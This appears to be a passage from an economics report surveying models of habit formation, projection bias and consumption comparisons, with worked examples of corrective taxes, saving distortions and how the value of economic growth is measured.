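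Internal habits still change how an economy behaves. In *Habit Formation, Catching Up with the Joneses, and Economic Growth*, Alvarez-Cuadrado, Monteiro and Turnovsky (2004) attribute the difference from the standard model to an externality when habits are external, and to people's wish to smooth the rate at which their consumption changes as well as its level when habits are internal. People with internal habits may adjust slowly to new opportunities, but they already take account of what they will get used to.

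### People who don't foresee their own adaptation

The agreement between person and planner requires people to predict how much their tastes will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people get the direction of such changes right but underestimate their size. In their model a person in state s′, who tries to predict the utility of consuming c in a future state s, arrives at

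(1 − b) × u(c, s) + b × u(c, s′).

(They write α for b.) At b = 0 the prediction is correct, and at b = 1 the person expects tastes to stay as they are now. With habits, the state is the benchmark. A biased person knows that a larger house will come to seem normal, but underestimates how much this will matter.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people without kidney disease rated life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. Among people waiting for a kidney transplant, those who got one were less happy a year later than they had predicted, and those who didn't were happier. Patients may use such a scale differently from healthy people, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that more precise scales widened the gap. Getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes narrowed it.

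Other experiments involve actual choices with smaller stakes. In one, people given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Buyers guessed on average that sellers would ask $4.39, which was too low by 44 percent of the gap between the two prices. Sellers guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, which was too high by 46 percent of the gap. In another experiment, office workers chose snacks for the following week. Among those who would receive the snack just after lunch, 42 percent chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they chose, compared with 26 percent if they had just eaten.

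A gap in prices is not the same thing as b, and it takes a leap to get from mugs to living standards. Still, the numbers suggest what a bias of moderate size would do. In Ljungqvist and Uhlig's economy with an internal habit and φ = 0, a biased person counts only a fraction 1 − b of the harm from next year's benchmark. The tax that would make up for the rest is

τ = bαβ / (1 − (1 − b)αβ).

With α = 0.5, β = 0.97 and b = 0.45, people consume 1.71 instead of the 1.44 that would be best for them, and the corrective tax is 30 percent. At b = 1, where people completely ignore their own adaptation, they consume 2 and the tax is αβ, both the same as for an external habit, where people ignore their effect on others. Economists call this extreme myopic habits. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a review by Muellbauer, who concluded that the evidence seemed to favour it over perfect foresight.

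Their own analysis concerns saving. A person has a fixed income to spread over several periods, can borrow and save at zero interest, and gets utility from consumption minus a habit that builds up with past consumption. If the initial habit is low enough, the best plan is to raise consumption over time, so that the person always consumes more than they're used to. A biased person plans to spend too much early on, and at b = 1 they plan to spend the same amount in every period.

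They may not keep even to that plan. Loewenstein and colleagues prove for three periods that, as the habit builds up, the person consumes more in the next period than planned and so saves less. The result holds for many common utility functions, including isoelastic ones. The person also comes to value additional income more than they expected, which could lead them to work longer hours or retire later than planned. An earlier version of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* links the bias to excessive pursuit of a high material standard of living. The published paper is more cautious about work, since its argument there assumes that people don't get used to leisure. It also acknowledges evidence that people predict their retirement dates fairly well, although standard retirement ages may help them do so.

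Projection bias makes people misjudge what growth is worth to them, even if nobody cares about anyone else's consumption. This problem needs a different remedy from the harm that spending does to neighbours, because people who learned how quickly they would adapt would have a selfish reason to consume less. Learning how much their spending bothered the neighbours would give them no such reason. The bias also affects how people judge losses. The healthy people in the dialysis studies overestimated how bad a loss would be, so people may likewise be willing to pay too much for protection against a fall in living standards.

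### Benchmarks that parents pass on

Adaptation can also span generations. *Optimal growth when tastes are inherited* (de la Croix and Michel, 1999) models children who get used to their parents' standard of living and later judge their own consumption against it. Each person lives for three periods. They acquire their aspirations as a child, then work, consume and save as an adult, and live off their savings in old age. The benchmark is the family's own past consumption, but no member of the family sets their own benchmark.

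The parents in this model are selfish, so they ignore how their spending affects their children's aspirations. The planner takes this effect into account and therefore wants adults to consume less. De la Croix and Michel show that a subsidy on saving, combined with lump-sum payments and taxes, produces the planner's outcome, and that the subsidy is always positive. In their numerical example, adult utility is ln(c − αa), where c is the adult's own consumption, a is the parents' consumption and α = 0.65. If β is the weight the planner gives each generation relative to the one before, the subsidy multiplies the return on saving by 1/(1 − αβ) in the steady state, which is 2.8 at β = 0.99 and about 1.5 at β = 0.5.

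Selfish parents make this economy poorer in the long run, with steady-state output of 9.9 in the market and 13.5 under a planner with β = 0.99. Inherited aspirations account for most of the difference, since setting α = 0 in the same equations raises market output to about 13.1. On the way to the steady state, aspirations can rise faster than wages. Adults then save less so that they can maintain the standard of living they grew up with, and the economy contracts until aspirations fall again. An external benchmark can therefore lead to both too much consumption and too little growth.

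As the economy develops from a low starting point, two of the early generations are better off in the market without the subsidy, at the expense of all later ones. There is also little evidence for inherited benchmarks. De la Croix and Michel quote Gary Becker's observation that Indian adults who move to the United States often keep eating the food they grew up with. This shows that childhood tastes last, but not that people measure their standard of living against their parents'.

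The result depends heavily on the assumption that parents are selfish. If they valued their children's utility as much as the planner does, they would take the harm into account themselves, and the family would behave like one long-lived person with an internal habit. De la Croix and Michel leave this case open, but suggest that altruistic parents might hold back to make their children less demanding. Many growth models assume something close to this altruism by having households live forever. When growth takes several decades, an internal habit in such a model depends on parents looking ahead on their children's behalf.

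### A mixture of both habits

People may well compare themselves with their own past and with others at the same time. With D as the weight on their own past, as in Abel's function, the difference form with a lag of one year gives a corrective tax of

τ = αβ(1 − D) / (1 − Dαβ).

This is the tax for projection bias with 1 − D in place of b, because in both cases people count only part of the harm. With α = 0.5, β = 0.97 and equal weights on the two kinds of past consumption, the tax is 32 percent, about two thirds of the tax for a purely external habit. It is more than half because people already subtract the harm to their own future, which makes the harm to others larger relative to what they think they gain. If they also fail to foresee 45 percent of their own adaptation, the tax rises to 41 percent.

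The answer can change when people decide when to consume instead of how much to work. Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich (2002), in *Income Taxation with Habit Formation and Consumption Externalities*, combine an internal habit with concern for others' current consumption. Output in their economy is proportional to capital, and nobody chooses how long to work. Each person cares about h, their consumption minus a fraction of what they consumed last year, and about the average C:

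u = h^(1−σ) × C^(θσ) / (1 − σ).

(Here θ measures the effect of others' consumption, not productivity.)

In this economy, an externality does no damage if its effect on others is always the same fraction of the benefit to the consumer. Moving consumption from this year to next then changes both in the same proportion, so people choose the right timing. With the utility function above, the fraction is proportional to h/C, which is constant when consumption grows at a constant rate, so the market is then efficient. If growth speeds up or slows down, h/C changes. For example, if people subtract half of last year's consumption, h/C is 0.51 at 2 percent growth and 0.52 at 5 percent. People get the timing wrong until growth becomes steady, and the optimal tax approaches zero in the long run.

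*Welfare Implications of the Interaction Between Habits and Consumption Externalities* (Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich, 2006) states more generally that the market is inefficient when others' consumption and habit-adjusted consumption are not perfect substitutes. *Consumption Externalities, Habit Formation and Equilibrium Efficiency* (Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich, 2004) finds that, when preferences simply add and subtract the various kinds of consumption, the externality causes inefficiency only if it interacts with habits. An internal habit needs no correction on its own, but it can make an otherwise harmless externality cause inefficiency.

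The 2002 model does not cover envy, however. To keep the planner's problem well behaved, Alonso-Carrera and colleagues restrict θ and σ so that a rise in others' consumption never lowers a person's utility, though it can still make that person want to consume more or less. The model therefore shows how the two habits can interact, but not which way the tax should go when people are envious.

Unlike this fading tax, Ljungqvist and Uhlig's stays at αβ permanently. In their model, people compare their consumption, but not their leisure, with other people's, so the choice between the two remains distorted even in the steady state. Studies of external habits in economies with capital fit this explanation. Gómez (2007), in *Equilibrium Efficiency in the Ramsey Model with Habit Formation*, finds that the market is efficient in the steady state but not during the transition to it. Turnovsky and Monteiro,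 in *Consumption Externalities, Production Externalities and Efficient Capital Accumulation under Time Non-separable Preferences*, show that a consumption externality on its own distorts the long run only if people can vary how much they work.

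## When saving and growth are not distorted

If people overvalue consumption by the same proportion at every date, they divide it between dates just as the planner would. They save in order to consume later, and their later consumption will bother the neighbours too. Overvaluing consumption therefore doesn't necessarily make people save too little or the economy grow too slowly.

### Why the overvaluation cancels

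Consider many identical people who live indefinitely, work a fixed number of hours and compare their consumption with the current average. Someone who consumes one unit less this year can consume R units more next year. They save up to the point where

MU_t = βR × MU_(t+1).

Here MU is the marginal utility of the person's own consumption, with the average held fixed. The planner follows the same rule, except that MU becomes the gain to each person when everyone consumes one more unit.

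In the difference form, the private gain is (c − αC)^(−γ). A one-unit rise in the average costs the person α times that amount, so the planner counts

(1 − α) × (c − αC)^(−γ).

In the ratio form, the private gain is c^(−γ) × C^(−η(1−γ)), which equals C^(−[γ + η(1−γ)]) when everyone consumes the same. The harm from a higher average is η times as large, so the planner counts

(1 − η) × C^(−[γ + η(1−γ)]).

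The factor 1 − α or 1 − η is the same this year and next, so it drops out of the planner's rule. For example, suppose consumption will rise from 100 to 102 in the difference form with γ = 2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.97. A person will save a little more only if the return exceeds 7.3 percent. The planner values a unit of consumption half as much as the person does in both years, and so requires the same 7.3 percent.

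Arrow and Dasgupta prove that when work is fixed, the market follows the planner's path if and only if the harm from average consumption is a constant fraction of the benefit from one's own consumption, with both measured where everyone consumes the same amount. The result also holds with many kinds of capital, including exhaustible resources. They trace the idea to the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who had suggested to Arrow about fifty years earlier that conspicuous consumption might encourage saving as well as spending.

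Both standard forms of utility meet the condition, but others do not. One that does not is ln c − 0.5 ln(1 + C), where comparison matters more as society gets richer. The harm is a quarter of the benefit when everyone consumes 1 and three eighths when everyone consumes 3, so the planner counts 75 percent of the private gain in the poorer society and 62.5 percent in the richer one. While consumption is rising, the planner would shift some of it earlier, so the market saves too much and grows too fast. If comparison mattered less as society got richer, the market would save too little.

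Once consumption settles at a constant level, the fraction stops changing and the distortion disappears. Liu and Turnovsky (2005) similarly find, in *Consumption externalities, production externalities, and long-run macroeconomic efficiency*, that with fixed labour supply, consumption externalities cause no long-run distortion, though their effects on the transition depend on preferences. In *Conspicuous Consumption, Economic Growth, and Taxation*, Fisher and Hof (2000) also find several types of utility function for which the market and the planner agree, and give conditions under which an economy with consumption externalities looks the same as one without them. The difference form with a current benchmark is an example when labour supply is fixed. Marginal utility in equilibrium is proportional to C^(−γ) whatever the value of α, so the comparison does not affect saving.

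### Comparisons can raise the growth rate

In the ratio form, comparison can change how fast an economy grows without making that rate wrong. Suppose the return on capital stays at R however much capital people accumulate, as in the simplest models of endogenous growth, where saving determines the long-run growth rate. If consumption grows by a factor G each period, the saving rule becomes

G^(γ + η(1−γ)) = βR.

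When γ is above 1, a larger η lowers the exponent and raises G through emulation. People want additional consumption more when others have more, so they save for a future in which society is richer. Comparison has no effect on growth when γ = 1 and slows it when γ is below 1. In each case the planner chooses the same G as the market because 1 − η cancels.

Many growth models add a second externality, which does distort saving. In Paul Romer's 1986 model, one firm's investment adds to knowledge that makes other firms more productive, so investors receive less than the full return to society. The table shows annual growth rates from the formula with γ = 2 and β = 0.97. Capital earns society a 7 percent return, and investors receive either the full 7 percent or only 5 percent.

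| Weight on comparison, η | Planner | Market, investors receive 7 percent | Market, investors receive 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 percent | 1.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 0.8 | 3.1 percent | 3.1 percent | 1.5 percent |

The market economy grows at the right rate when investors receive the full return on their capital, but too slowly when they receive only part of it, even if people don't compare their consumption with others'. With only a partial return, such comparison raises the market's growth rate but raises the planner's by more, so the gap between them widens from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. An economist who saw only that this economy grew too slowly might blame envy, but it does so because investors don't receive the full return.

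### When the benchmark lags

With a lagged benchmark, today's consumption does its harm tomorrow, and the size of that harm depends on how well off people will be by then. Let the benchmark in the difference form be α times last year's average consumption. If the amount above the benchmark grows by a factor g over the next year, the harm as a share of today's enjoyment is

αβ × g^(−γ).

At a constant growth rate this share doesn't change, so it cancels as before, and the market's long-run growth rate is right. But the share changes when growth speeds up or slows down. With α = 0.5, β = 0.97 and γ = 2, the share is 44 percent when g is 1.05 and 47 percent when g is 1.02.

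In a poor country that is catching up, growth is fast at first and then slows. The planner counts 56 percent of the private gain from consumption in the fast years and 53 percent later, and would therefore consume slightly more in the fast years than the market does. As a result, the market saves a little too much and the economy grows too fast for a time. If growth is about to accelerate, the planner puts more weight on later consumption than people do, so the market saves too little and the economy grows too slowly until its growth rate is steady again.

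Logarithmic utility is an exception. If utility is ln c − η ln X, where X is last year's average consumption, the harm from consumption is always βη times the benefit, so the market's saving is optimal even during the transition.

These transitional errors may be small. Turnovsky and Monteiro cite Carroll, Overland and Weil (1997) and Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues for the finding that internal and external habits lead to similar behaviour at plausible parameter values. An economy of identical people with internal habits follows the planner's path, so a market with external habits that behaves similarly must be close to that path. This applies only if the amount of work is fixed.

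### When people choose how long to work

People work too much if they can choose their hours and don't compare their leisure with that of others, whether or not they can save. Arrow and Dasgupta find that the market also has too much capital in the long run.

People add capital until its return falls to the level at which they no longer want to save more. That level depends on their patience, not on how many hours they work, so capital per hour of work is the same in the market as under the planner. If people work more hours, they accumulate more capital in proportion.

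For example, suppose utility is logarithmic in both consumption and leisure, workers receive two thirds of output, and people consume 80 percent of it. If they spend a third of their time working and the strength of consumption comparisons is η = 0.5, the planner would have them work only a fifth of it. Hours, capital, output and consumption would all be 40 percent lower than in the market economy, but the saving rate would still be 20 percent and long-run growth would be the same.

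Fisher and Hof (2000), in *Relative Consumption and Endogenous Labour Supply in the Ramsey Model*, also find too much consumption, work and capital in the long run, and show that a consumption tax can correct all three. Turnovsky and Monteiro reach the same conclusion for a lagged benchmark. In their model, a consumption tax that varies over time corrects the distortion from comparison, and a tax or subsidy on capital income is needed only to correct spillovers between producers.

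The long-run growth rate in Turnovsky and Monteiro's model depends only on technology and population. With constant returns to scale, output grows at the same rate as the population, for the market and the planner alike. If capital also makes other producers more productive, output grows faster than the population. In both cases, comparison affects the level of output and the path the economy takes to reach it, but not the long-run growth rate. The market ends up with a larger capital stock than the planner would choose, so it has to accumulate more along the way, but it need not have too much capital at every point. In one plausible example, Turnovsky and Monteiro find that after a rise in productivity the market has first too much capital, then too little, and then too much again.

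When people compare wealth instead of consumption, someone who saves gains status immediately at the expense of everyone who now ranks lower, so consumption is no longer the only source of harm. Fisher and Hof (2006), in *The Quest for Status and Endogenous Labor Supply*, find that people who compare wealth again end up with too much capital and consumption, but may work too little in the long run.

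### Abel's model of two generations

People live indefinitely in the models so far. In Abel's 2005 model, they live for two periods of about 30 years each. The young work a fixed amount and save, and the old live on their savings. This raises the question of how to divide consumption between the young and the old alive at the same time, which doesn't arise when everyone is identical.

Utility has the ratio form, and the benchmark is a geometric average of what the young and the old currently consume. The weights can differ by age. Old people's consumption has weight a in a young person's benchmark, and young people's consumption has weight b in an old person's. Everyone discounts their own old age by β per period. The planner discounts each generation's total utility by ρ relative to the generation before, and may be more or less patient than individuals.

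The planner's long-run path has to meet two conditions. The first is the modified golden rule, which determines how much capital to accumulate:

ρf′(k*) = G^(γ + η(1−γ)).

In this formula, k* is the best productivity-adjusted amount of capital per worker, f′(k*) is the gross return on capital over one period, and G is the growth factor of productivity. The exponent is the same as in the endogenous growth model. If γ is above 1 and productivity is growing, comparison lowers the return the planner requires, so the planner wants more capital. In Abel's numerical example, γ is 4, productivity grows by 1.8 percent a year, and the planner discounts by 1 percent a year. The required annual return falls from 8.5 percent at η = 0 to 5.6 percent at η = 0.5. If γ equals 1 or productivity is constant, comparison doesn't change the best amount of capital.

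The market may miss this target because people live for only two periods and nobody now alive saves on behalf of later generations. An economy can therefore have too much or too little capital even if nobody compares. The government can correct this with lump-sum transfers between young and old, as in a pay-as-you-go pension system. In the main set of examples, the market would have too much capital without the transfers, so the best policy reduces saving by taxing the young between 2.8 and 7.0 percent of output and paying the money to the old. The transfer is largest when η is zero.

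The second condition concerns the division between young and old, and this is where comparison creates a need for a tax on capital income. If r is the total consumption of the old divided by that of the young on the planner's path, the best tax is 1 − Ψ, where

Ψ = r × [1 − η + ηb + ηbr] / [(1 − η + ηa)r + ηa].

Ψ is the value the planner puts on consumption in old age relative to consumption in youth, divided by the relative value that individuals put on it. If each generation compares itself only with its own members, a and b are zero and Ψ equals 1. Consumption then does harm equal to the same fraction of its benefit in youth as in old age. This fraction cancels when the two are compared, so there is no reason to tax capital income.

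If the young compare themselves with the old but the old don't compare themselves with the young, spending in retirement does additional harm. The government should then tax capital income to encourage people to consume more of their lifetime income while young. If only the old compare themselves with the other generation, it should subsidise capital income. Neither how the economy produces output nor how fast productivity grows affects the best tax.

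When the benchmark gives everyone alive equal weight, the tax on the return on saving has the sign of ρ − β, at least for γ above 1. It is zero if the planner is as patient as individuals are, positive if the planner is more patient and negative if less patient. Abel explains that a more patient planner favours later generations and so wants to give the young more at any given date, which the tax does by discouraging people from saving so much for their own old age.

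A patient planner needs the tax on capital income because the benchmark is a geometric average. One more unit of consumption raises such an average more if it goes to someone who consumes little. Under a patient planner those people are the old, so each unit they consume does more harm. Patience alone doesn't call for the tax, since at η = 0 a patient planner also gives the young more than the old but can do so with transfers alone. If the benchmark were an ordinary average, a unit would raise it by the same amount whoever consumed it, and the model would need no tax on capital income in the long run, however patient the planner was. The sign rule therefore depends on the choice of average, for which there is little evidence either way.

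The taxes in Abel's examples are also small. At η = 0.5 with equal weights, where individuals discount by 2 percent a year and the planner by 1 percent, the best tax is 2.7 percent of the annual net return on capital. It stays below 10 percent in his other calculations. In an economy where people choose how long to work and don't compare leisure, the best tax on earnings at the same η is 50 percent.

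De la Croix and Michel, by contrast, found that saving always needs a subsidy when children inherit their parents' standard of living. Abel attributes this to the fact that only working-age adults have a benchmark in their model. If instead only old people had a benchmark, based on how the previous generation lived in old age, the best policy would be a tax on saving.

Abel's paper shows that markets can misallocate consumption between young and old, in a direction that depends on who compares themselves with whom and on the planner's patience. It does not show that people who compare themselves with others generally consume too much. The paper's model fixes the amount of work, so people can't consume more in total by giving up leisure, and the corrective tax on capital income can be positive, zero or negative.

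### Visible and less visible goods

An economy can save the right amount and still spend its income badly. *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*, a reply to Arrow and Dasgupta, points out that people can compare only the goods they see. It shows that when the amount of work is fixed, the market produces too much visible consumption and too little other consumption in the long run.

People can spend too much on visible goods and still save the right amount. Suppose utility is ln v − 0.5 ln V + ln h, where v is a person's visible consumption, such as cars, V is its average across people, and h is consumption that others don't see, such as insurance. People spend half of their budget on each kind, but the planner would spend only a third on visible goods. If everyone's budget rises by 1 percent, each person gains three quarters of what they would gain if only their own budget rose by 1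 percent. This fraction is the same at every date, so people save as much as the planner would.

If people overvalue consumption by the same proportion at every date, the interest rate correctly reflects the planner's tradeoff between consumption at two dates. The wage doesn't correctly reflect the tradeoff between consumption and leisure if people compare their consumption with others' but not their leisure, because they then overvalue only consumption. The same problem can arise when people accept danger for higher pay. The economy can therefore grow at the planner's rate while people give up too much free time or safety for the consumption that growth provides.

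## What growth is worth to one person and to everyone

Wages misstate what more consumption is worth to everyone, and the size of the error depends on the size of the gain. So halving every market figure because people care half as much about relative consumption is usually wrong.

### Three ways to value the same gain

We can value a rise in consumption by how much free time people would give up for it, assuming nobody compares their leisure with other people's. They have to give up something they don't compare, because if they gave up consumption at another date, the overvaluation would cancel, as it does when they save. Let utility be u(c, C) − An, where n is hours of work and A is the disutility of an hour. Everyone consumes C_0 at first, and the gain would raise consumption to C_1.

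The private valuation is the extra work a person would do to have C_1 while everyone else stays at C_0:

P = [u(C_1, C_0) − u(C_0, C_0)] / A.

The planner's valuation is the extra work per person that would just cancel the gain if everyone received C_1 and everyone did the work:

S = [u(C_1, C_1) − u(C_0, C_0)] / A.

Wages record a third quantity. If an hour of work produces θ units of consumption, the gain costs

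M = (C_1 − C_0) / θ

hours at the going wage. People choose their hours so that one more unit of consumption is worth exactly 1/θ hours to them, with everyone else's consumption unchanged. M therefore equals P for a very small gain. For a larger one, M exceeds P, because M values every unit as highly as the first.

This example uses Ljungqvist and Uhlig's difference form with γ = 2, α = 0.5 and A = 1, and assumes that an hour of work produces a quarter of a unit. In the market, people then work four hours a day and consume one unit. The table shows each valuation as extra minutes of daily work.

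| Rise in consumption | At the market wage (M) | One person gains alone (P) | Everyone gains (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| doubling | 240 | 80 | 60 |
| tenfold | 2,160 | 114 | 108 |

Valued at the market wage, a tenfold rise is worth more hours than there are in a day. Nobody would give up that much time for it. The wage measures only the value of the next unit, so it can't be used to value such a large rise.

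### Why a vote can agree with the planner

Suppose these people vote on a plan that would double everyone's consumption in return for 70 more minutes of work a day. Each would work the extra 70 minutes if only their own consumption doubled. But they know the plan would double everyone else's too, which makes the gain worth only 60 minutes to each of them, so they all vote no.

The planner would also reject the plan. When people are alike, the planner's total is one person's utility multiplied by the number of people, so a plan raises the total exactly when it makes each voter better off. In the earlier example, where people choose to consume 2 and the planner would choose 1.41, everyone would vote for a rule limiting consumption to 1.41. They have the same preferences when they make market choices, but there each person can change only their own consumption, while the rule changes everyone's.

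An estimate of the value of growth from such a vote would already account for comparison, so correcting for it would count the effect twice. This holds only if voters understand that the benchmark will rise and the vote covers both the gain and what everyone pays for it. When a survey asks people how much they would give up for a 10 percent raise, they may imagine that only they receive it. If people differ, a majority can also approve a plan that harms the minority more than it benefits the majority.

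How one asks the question matters even when the gain is not in consumption. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2013), in *State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time*, study public goods that build up or wear down over time, such as the climate. Economists usually add up what each person would pay for a little more of a public good and compare the total with its cost. Suppose a person with α = 0.5 would give up $100 of consumption for a small improvement if nobody else paid. If everyone else paid as much as this person did, the benchmark would fall and giving up each dollar would hurt half as much, so the person would give up about $200.

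Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman find that when researchers ask what people would pay on their own, the government should usually provide more of the good than the answers suggest, because people compare their consumption with others'. This reason for providing more disappears if researchers ask what people would pay when everyone else pays too, provided that people compare themselves only with others' current consumption. It does not fully disappear when people compare themselves with others' past consumption. A likely reason is that people in this model live for only two periods. Lower consumption today reduces the standard by which the next generation will judge its own consumption, and nobody asks that generation what this is worth to it. Identical people who lived forever would take that lower standard into account when they voted.

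### The gap for a small gain

For a very small gain, S / P is 1 − α in the difference form and 1 − η in the ratio form with a current benchmark. This is also the fraction of earnings that people keep under the corrective tax. α and η can also be read as what Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman call the degree of positionality, the share of the benefit from the last dollar spent that comes from having more relative to others. If this share is 30 percent, a dollar for everyone is worth 70 percent as much to each person as a dollar for that person alone.

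The gap exists at market prices even when those prices lead people to save the right amount. It therefore affects official measures of progress that use prices to add things up, such as genuine saving, which subtracts the resources a country uses up from what it adds to its capital, including natural capital. In *Genuine Saving and Positional Externalities*, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2017) show that the usual formula needs an extra term for the harm from comparison unless policy has already corrected that harm. With a full corrective tax, people face the planner's tradeoff, and after-tax prices already reflect it. In a working-paper version, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman conclude from a numerical example for the United States and Sweden that conventional measures greatly overestimate the improvement in welfare.

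### Why the fraction changes for a large gain

In the table above, the planner values a 1 percent rise in consumption at half the private figure, a doubling at three quarters and a tenfold rise at 95 percent. The gap narrows because utility depends on consumption above a benchmark of half the average, and at γ = 2 utility approaches a ceiling as that excess grows. The excess is 0.5 at first. It rises to 9.5 for a person whose consumption alone rises tenfold, and to 5 for each person if everyone's does. An excess of 5 takes people 90 percent of the way from their initial utility to the ceiling, and 9.5 takes them 95 percent of the way.

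The pattern depends on the form of utility. The next table gives the planner's valuation as a percentage of the private valuation when the weight on comparison (α or η) is 0.5.

| Form of utility | 1 percent rise | Doubling | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| difference, γ = 1 | 50 | 63 | 78 | 87 |
| difference, γ = 2 | 50 | 75 | 95 | 99 |
| ratio, γ = 0.5 | 50 | 46 | 36 | 24 |
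| ratio, γ = 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ratio, γ = 2 | 50 | 59 | 76 | 91 |

Among these cases, the ratio form with logarithmic utility is the only one in which the social valuation is the same fraction of the private valuation for a gain of any size. When γ is above 1, the two valuations converge in both forms as the gain grows. When γ is below 1, they move apart in the ratio form, because utility has no upper limit and a person who pulls far ahead of everyone else keeps benefiting.

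Comparison still matters in a rich society. At γ = 2, the planner values the next unit of consumption at half its private value, however rich people become. The two valuations of a very large total gain are close only because, under both, most of the value comes from the early increases in consumption.

Multiplying the market figure by one half fails for a different reason. For a doubling in the first example, it gives 120 minutes, twice the planner's valuation of 60, because it ignores the fall in marginal utility as people get richer. Halving the private valuation accounts for that fall but gives only 40 minutes, because it uses the path that marginal utility follows when one person gets richer alone.

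### Risks that people face alone and risks they share

In the difference form, people are more averse to risks they face alone than to risks that everyone shares. For a gamble taken alone, Ljungqvist and Uhlig's measure of relative risk aversion, the local curvature of utility, is

γ × c / (c − αC) = γ / (1 − α),

since c equals C at the start. For a gamble that changes everyone's consumption by the same percentage, it is just γ. With γ = 2 and α = 0.8, the two values are 10 and 2.

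From these values Ljungqvist and Uhlig derive how much of their average consumption people would give up to remove fluctuations with a standard deviation of σ. The approximation is half of risk aversion times σ². It gives

γσ² / [2(1 − α)]

for fluctuations in one person's consumption that have nothing to do with anyone else's, and

γσ² / 2

for fluctuations that everyone shares, if the payment steadies everyone's consumption. The person in the earlier insurance example, who can steady only their own consumption, would pay

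[1 − α/(1 − α)] × γσ² / 2.

The table gives these premiums as percentages of consumption for γ = 2 and σ = 10 percent.

| α | Own separate risk | Shared risk, everyone protected | Shared risk, one person protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

At α = 0.8, a person would have to receive about 3 percent of consumption to accept the individual protection, but would pay 5 percent to remove a risk of the same size that was unrelated to anyone else. Steadying the whole economy is worth 1 percent.

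A constant tax on earnings doesn't change the premiums in this economy, because it lowers consumption by the same proportion in good times and bad. The result is different with a lagged benchmark. In one of Ljungqvist and Uhlig's simulations, with γ = 5, α = 0.8 and productivity shocks of 4 percent, uncertainty costs an individual 0.64 percent of consumption without the tax and 0.17 percent with the best tax.

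The ratio form produces a smaller gap. Risk aversion is γ for a gamble taken alone and γ + η(1 − γ) for a shared one, or 2 and 1.5 when γ = 2 and η = 0.5. With logarithmic utility both equal 1, so comparison doesn't change attitudes to risk, even though it halves the value of growth. When γ is below 1, people are more averse to the shared gamble than to the private one.

### Measuring curvature with the wrong gamble

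Risk aversion also determines how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as people get richer, so an economist valuing a large gain needs to know which kind of risk the estimate of risk aversion comes from. In both forms, the planner values a gain of any size by multiplying the market value of one more unit by 1 − α or 1 − η, then letting that value fall as consumption rises, according to the curvature for shared gambles.

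In the example where people work four hours a day, another unit is worth four hours at the wage and two hours to the planner. With the shared curvature of 2, the planner values a doubling at 2 × (1 − 1/2) hours, or 60 minutes, and a tenfold rise at 2 × (1 − 1/10) hours, or 108 minutes. Both figures match the direct calculation.

Suppose an economist who knows nothing about comparison studies how these people respond to small private gambles. The economist finds a curvature of 4, puts it into ordinary isoelastic utility and takes the value of the first unit from the wage. As a measure of what growth is worth to everyone, the resulting estimate is too high for a doubling of consumption, at 70 minutes, and too low for a tenfold rise, at 80 minutes. The economist overstates both the value of the first additional unit and how fast the value of further units falls. These two errors cancel when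 consumption rises about 2.7 times.

If an economist then learned that α was 0.5 and halved the results, the new estimates would be 35 minutes for the doubling and 40 for the tenfold rise, both further from the truth than before. Correcting the value of the first unit but not the curvature can therefore be worse than correcting neither. The calculations of acceptable extinction risk later in the report depend heavily on curvature, and the gains they consider may be this large or larger.

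### When destroying output raises welfare

In the models discussed so far, more consumption for everyone is worth something unless people care only about relative consumption. In Campbell and Cochrane's 1999 model, however, a society can gain by occasionally destroying output, as Ljungqvist and Uhlig argued in *Comment on the Campbell-Cochrane Habit Model* (2015).

The model sets the habit indirectly, through the surplus ratio, which is the share of consumption above the habit and averages about 5.7 percent. When consumption departs from its trend, the ratio moves by a multiple of the departure, called the sensitivity. The sensitivity is 16.5 at the usual ratio and higher when the ratio is low, which makes people especially afraid of further losses in a recession and helps the model match stock prices.

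Suppose consumption is 100, the habit is 94.3, and the government destroys 1 percent of output for one month. If we ignore growth and the habit's slow drift, the model's formulas give the following path.

| | Consumption | Sensitivity for the next change | Surplus ratio | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 16.5 | 5.70 percent | 94.30 |
| During | 99 | 19.3 | 4.83 percent | 94.22 |
| After | 100 | lower than at the start | 5.86 percent | 94.14 |

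The surplus ratio is more sensitive to consumption when the recovery starts than it was when the fall started, so it rises by more than it fell. The habit falls twice, the second time even though consumption is rising. After the bad month, the gap between people's consumption and the habit is about 3 percent larger than before, and this advantage fades by only 13 percent a year. With the model's discount rate and γ of 2, and no later shocks, the discounted gain in utility is about six times the loss in the month of destruction.

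Destroying much less than 1 percent of output can also raise welfare. Ljungqvist and Uhlig found that, starting from the usual surplus ratio, destroying less than 0.1 percent once is enough. That is a quarter of the standard deviation of monthly consumption in the model. Destroying a very small amount still lowers welfare, because sensitivity then changes too little to make up for the lost consumption. Campbell and Cochrane had looked at such marginal changes when they wrote in 1999 that more consumption was always socially desirable.

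Campbell and Cochrane (2015) replied in *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction*. They reproduced the gain and traced it to the model's monthly time step, which holds the sensitivity fixed for the whole month, however far consumption moves. They then ran the same experiment with daily steps, lowering consumption a little each day for 30 days and then restoring it in the same way. The gain disappeared, and destruction was always harmful. When the sensitivity can adjust during the experiment, the ratio rises back through the same values it fell through, and the habit ends where it began.

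In the daily version, a government could restore the gain by destroying output for a single day, but updating the sensitivity every hour would remove it again. In continuous time, whether destroying output helps depends on how the model treats sudden jumps. One extension lets consumption jump before the sensitivity can respond, so a government could make everyone better off by cutting off the electricity for a millisecond. Campbell and Cochrane use this example to show how absurd the result is. Another extension treats a jump as a very fast continuous movement, so destroying output brings no benefit.

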